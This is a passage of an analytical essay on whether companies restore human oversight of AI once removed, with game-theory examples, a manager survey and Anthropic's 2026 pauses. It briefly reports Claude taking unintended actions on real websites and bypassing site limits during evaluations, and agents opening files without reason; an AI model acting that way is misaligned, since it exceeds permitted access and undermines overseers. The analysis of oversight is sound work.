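Nobody can observe the first number directly, but a researcher could estimate it from similar insurers that use the same system and kept their reviewers. Those insurers, though, may have kept reviewers because their claims are riskier.

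Forced returns are hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that a lawsuit changes the conditions. In Michigan, it made false accusations more expensive for the agency, so human decisions would be expected to return even if oversight adjusts freely. There would be hysteresis if a legal threat strong enough to keep people in the process in 2013 would have been too weak to bring them back in 2015, but nobody knows whether that was so.

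A cleaner test would come from conditions that go back to what they were. AI capability rarely does, but prices can. Ravindran and colleagues cite a Gartner forecast that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves, which is more than many offshore agents cost. Gartner expects data centres to become more expensive and AI vendors to stop subsidising their prices. For now, Ravindran and colleagues put an Indian call-centre agent at 8 to 20 rupees a minute and a professionally managed voice AI system at 4 to 9. (They describe the gap as four- to fivefold, but these figures imply that people cost only about twice as much.)

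If AI prices did rise that far, the choices of companies that had dismissed their agents would show how sticky the decline was. Suppose a human agent costs $2.80 per resolved problem and rebuilding the call centre adds $0.60. With AI at $3, a company that still had its agents would keep them, while one that had dismissed them would stay with AI until the price passed $3.40. If both companies used people at $3, the decline would not be sticky. This would test cuts in staff rather than in oversight, but a researcher could use the same method for reviewers.

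### When competition brings people back

Competition can push companies to bring back human staff as well as to cut them. A company whose AI gives bad service may lose customers to a rival that kept its staff, and its managers can respond without waiting for a law or a court. Ford pays for its own recalls and appears in a public quality ranking every year. Klarna's chief executive describes human service as a "VIP" experience, so he evidently thinks it can attract customers. Competition also helps companies judge the effects of automation, since a bank that automates its phone lines can compare its complaints with those of a bank that didn't.

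Companies also compete for employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI developer Anthropic, says that when recruits join because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and is describing his own company's strategy, but the mechanism is plausible where skilled people are scarce and care about safety.

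Amodei also accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom. The optimistic argument works best when the people harmed by errors can take their business elsewhere. Michigan's claimants couldn't, and neither can a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi. When errors harm people who aren't customers, a company that restores its checks has to pay for those checks, while its customers may notice only a higher price or a longer wait.

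Rare errors weaken the incentive to keep checks, even if the company pays for the errors itself. Suppose an unchecked system has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a €20 million loss, and checks that would prevent it cost €600,000 a year. The expected loss is €1 million a year, so the checks are worth having. But a company without them has a 77 percent chance of going five years without a loss (0.95⁵), which would leave it €3 million ahead. It could use that money to undercut a more careful rival. Errors that appear late have a similar effect, because the manager who saved the money may have left by then.

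### An example with two companies

Suppose companies A and B sell the same AI-run service and have both stopped checking it. Each earns $10 million a year in profit. Restoring the checks would cost either company $2 million a year.

In one version, the errors affect customers, who notice them. If only one company restores its checks, customers worth $3 million in profit move to it from its rival. In the other version, the errors affect outsiders. Customers notice only that checks slow the service down, so if only one company restores its checks, it loses $1 million in profit to its rival. The table gives the yearly profits of A and B in millions of dollars.

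| | Customers notice the errors | Outsiders bear the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neither restores checks | A 10, B 10 | A 10, B 10 |
| Only A restores checks | A 11, B 7 | A 7, B 11 |
| Both restore checks | A 8, B 8 | A 8, B 8 |

When customers notice the errors, A makes more by restoring its checks whatever B does. It makes 11 instead of 10 if B leaves its checks off, and 8 instead of 7 if B restores them. The same is true of B, so both restore their checks and make 8 each. They would make 10 each if both left their checks off, but under competition either could then make 11 by restoring its own. Their customers benefit when both restore their checks.

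When outsiders bear the cost of errors, the same reasoning leads companies to leave the checks off. Company A makes $10 million instead of $7 million by leaving its checks off if B does too, and $11 million instead of $8 million if B restores its checks. If each unchecked company causes $5 million of damage a year, the two together gain $4 million by not checking, while outsiders lose $10 million.

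A court could change this by making each company pay for more than $3 million of the damage it causes, because the checks and the lost business together cost a company $3 million. A rule requiring both companies to check would cost each only $2 million, because neither would lose customers to the other.

The optimistic result also depends on how many customers notice. If only half of those who would leave learn about the errors, $1.5 million in profit moves instead of $3 million. That is less than the checks cost, so neither company restores them. Restoring the checks pays only if more than two-thirds of these customers notice.

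So far, nothing in the example is sticky, because the checks stay off only while the pressure that removed them lasts. Now suppose that rebuilding the checks costs $1.5 million a year when spread over several years. Even when all the customers notice, restoring the checks raises a company's profit by only $1 million before this cost, so both companies now leave them off. If they had never removed their checks, each would lose $1 million by dropping them, so both would keep them. This dependence on whether the checks were removed earlier is called hysteresis.

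The two causes call for different remedies. A one-off grant to pay for rebuilding the checks would overcome the hysteresis, because the companies would then want to keep them. It would have no lasting effect when the errors harm outsiders rather than the companies, since both companies would drop the checks again as soon as they could. The example also assumes a fixed number of companies, but the robotaxi industry lost most of its supervision partly because companies that had restored it left the market.

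### How managers value human review

Managers seem to care about human review, at least when saying so has no consequences for them. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine that they needed extra capacity for a long time. Managers at 730 randomly chosen firms read about standardised entry-level tasks, such as maintaining data, while those at the other 705 read about entry-level tasks that require judgment, such as preparing individual recommendations. All the managers then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring a beginner and how important it would be for a person to critically review the AI's results.

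The importance of human review averaged 4.32 for standardised tasks, on a scale that stops at 5. It was about 0.15 points higher for complex tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.25. The increase is small partly because the average could rise by only 0.68. Complexity had a larger effect on the decision to automate, lowering managers' willingness to use AI instead of a beginner by 0.54 points from an average of 3.21.

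The survey reached people who can make such decisions. In an earlier round, about 73 percent of those who answered were chief executives or board members. But only about 12 percent of the 11,748 firms contacted ended up in the sample. The sample covers manufacturing and the information economy (mainly IT, media and professional services) and overrepresents large firms.

The managers could favor human review without giving up anything else they wanted. In the two-company example, both chief executives could rate review 5 out of 5 and still leave the checks off, because each would lose $3 million by being the only one to restore them. The experiment also concerned new work, so it can't show whether managers would pay to restore checks they had already dropped.

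In the same survey, firms that used more kinds of AI rated human review slightly higher, by about 0.06 points for each additional kind, so using AI doesn't seem to make managers dismiss the need for review. Financial pressure may matter more. Among firms whose revenue had fallen and that expected further declines, 41 percent thought AI would reduce their hiring of experienced staff, who are often best able to review AI's work. The figure was 23 percent among firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. But this comparison was not planned in advance, and struggling firms differ from others in many ways.

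### Whether the cases carry over to capable AI agents

The claim in AI governance is mostly about systems more capable than Klarna's assistant or Michigan's fraud software, especially AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Whether competition would restore oversight of these agents depends on four conditions.

**Failures have to be visible to prompt a reversal.** An understaffed call centre soon has long queues, but an AI agent can complete its task well and also do something nobody wanted, such as opening files it had no reason to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) includes an incident from January that the company discovered only in August, because its first search had missed the relevant records. A business that merely uses AI agents may neither keep such records nor look for incidents, so it could take longer to notice a problem.

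**The company has to bear the losses.** An agent with internet access can harm people who have never dealt with the company that runs it, and in the worst case it would harm nearly everyone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Lawsuits and lost customers would make a company pay for some of the damage, but it can't lose more than it owns. So for a large enough disaster, the company's own losses would be too small a reason to check the agent's work.

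**Competent reviewers have to remain.** People who review AI agents' work could fall behind even if they forget nothing, because the work keeps getting harder to judge. Margondai and colleagues find that AI systems have often gone from well below expert level to expert level or above on well-defined tasks within one or two years. A company that dismissed its reviewers two years ago might rehire the same people and find they can no longer tell good work from bad. This matters less when checking work is much easier than doing it. For example, a programmer may be able to test whether code works without being able to write it.

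The habit of relying on AI could also make reviewers less careful. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically about its output. They also cite contrary evidence, including reviews of classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. The supply of future reviewers may shrink too. In Rost and Stephany's survey, 31 percent of managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners over the next two years, and only 5.5 percent expected an increase.

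**People have to be able to withdraw the system.** Uber and McDonald's could do this easily because they were only running tests. Withdrawing an agent is harder once it runs a company's purchasing and has written much of the software the company depends on. The company may still be able to withdraw it partially, for instance by removing its permission to make payments.

Errors by capable agents are likely to resemble Michigan's false accusations more than Klarna's unhelpful chats, because they can harm people who have little power over the company using the agents. These errors may also be harder to correct than Michigan's, because the people harmed may not realize it, while Michigan's claimants knew they had done nothing wrong. The reversals in customer service are therefore weak evidence that competition would restore oversight of such agents.

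### Anthropic's measures in autumn 2026

AI developers face this problem themselves, and two of Anthropic's recent decisions show what a company can do without waiting for its rivals. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). It had found that its AI model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, though it described the real-world impact as minimal (Anthropic, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026).

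Anthropic cut off the live web, restoring a limit it had lifted for these tests. This is almost a review reversal, but it doesn't require people to approve the model's actions again. The model can do less, so people have less to check.

The suspension shows that a developer can restore a limit quickly and on its own when doing so does little harm to its competitive position. Customers don't use Anthropic's internal evaluations, so they have no reason to switch to a rival when the tests lose internet access. The main drawback is probably that the tests become less realistic. In the two-company example's terms, Anthropic took on the burden of the check but lost almost no business by introducing it. It also had reasons to act besides its own test results, since some of the websites belonged to US government agencies and it had briefed the White House.

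The suspension is much weaker evidence about limits on products. If Anthropic cut off internet access for its customers' agents, many of those customers could move to another developer. The suspension also covers only evaluations, while some of the unintended actions happened during other internal use. Because it is a suspension, Anthropic may restore access once it has better safeguards, which could be reasonable.

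Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and that no incident prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models' capabilities to work such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

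The delay is restraint rather than a reversal, because Anthropic postponed a step instead of restoring a human check it had removed. It therefore isn't evidence against the view that declines in human oversight are sticky, though it does show that competition leaves a leading company some room to be careful.

How much room is uncertain. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic after the announcement. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading. That implies a price of about $91.50 beforehand, up from below $83 the previous week, so the shares were already moving by similar amounts for other reasons.

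A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether outsiders could tell a real pause from an ordinary gap between training runs, when the company would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Moving more than 100 people is harder to explain as part of an ordinary gap, but outsiders would still need to see Anthropic's plans to know when the next run would otherwise have started.

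Even a real pause seems to delay dangerous AI capabilities only a little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Anthropic's delay of a training run postpones these capabilities by a median of two to three days, or less than half a day for each week of delay in pretraining. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed only one training run and continued its other research.

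This is consistent with Amodei's description of six weeks as substantial. A six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over a rival while hardly changing when somebody develops a dangerous system. The company bears most of the burden of a delay whose small benefit everyone shares. *Pacing the Frontier* says each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping to this throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures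 Project's model, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Gould and Bostock explain that a waiting period has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei wants the law to require all frontier developers to wait longer, for 60 to 90 days, which would reduce the disadvantage of waiting alone. A US law would still leave Chinese competitors free to continue. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and would therefore probably require an international agreement.
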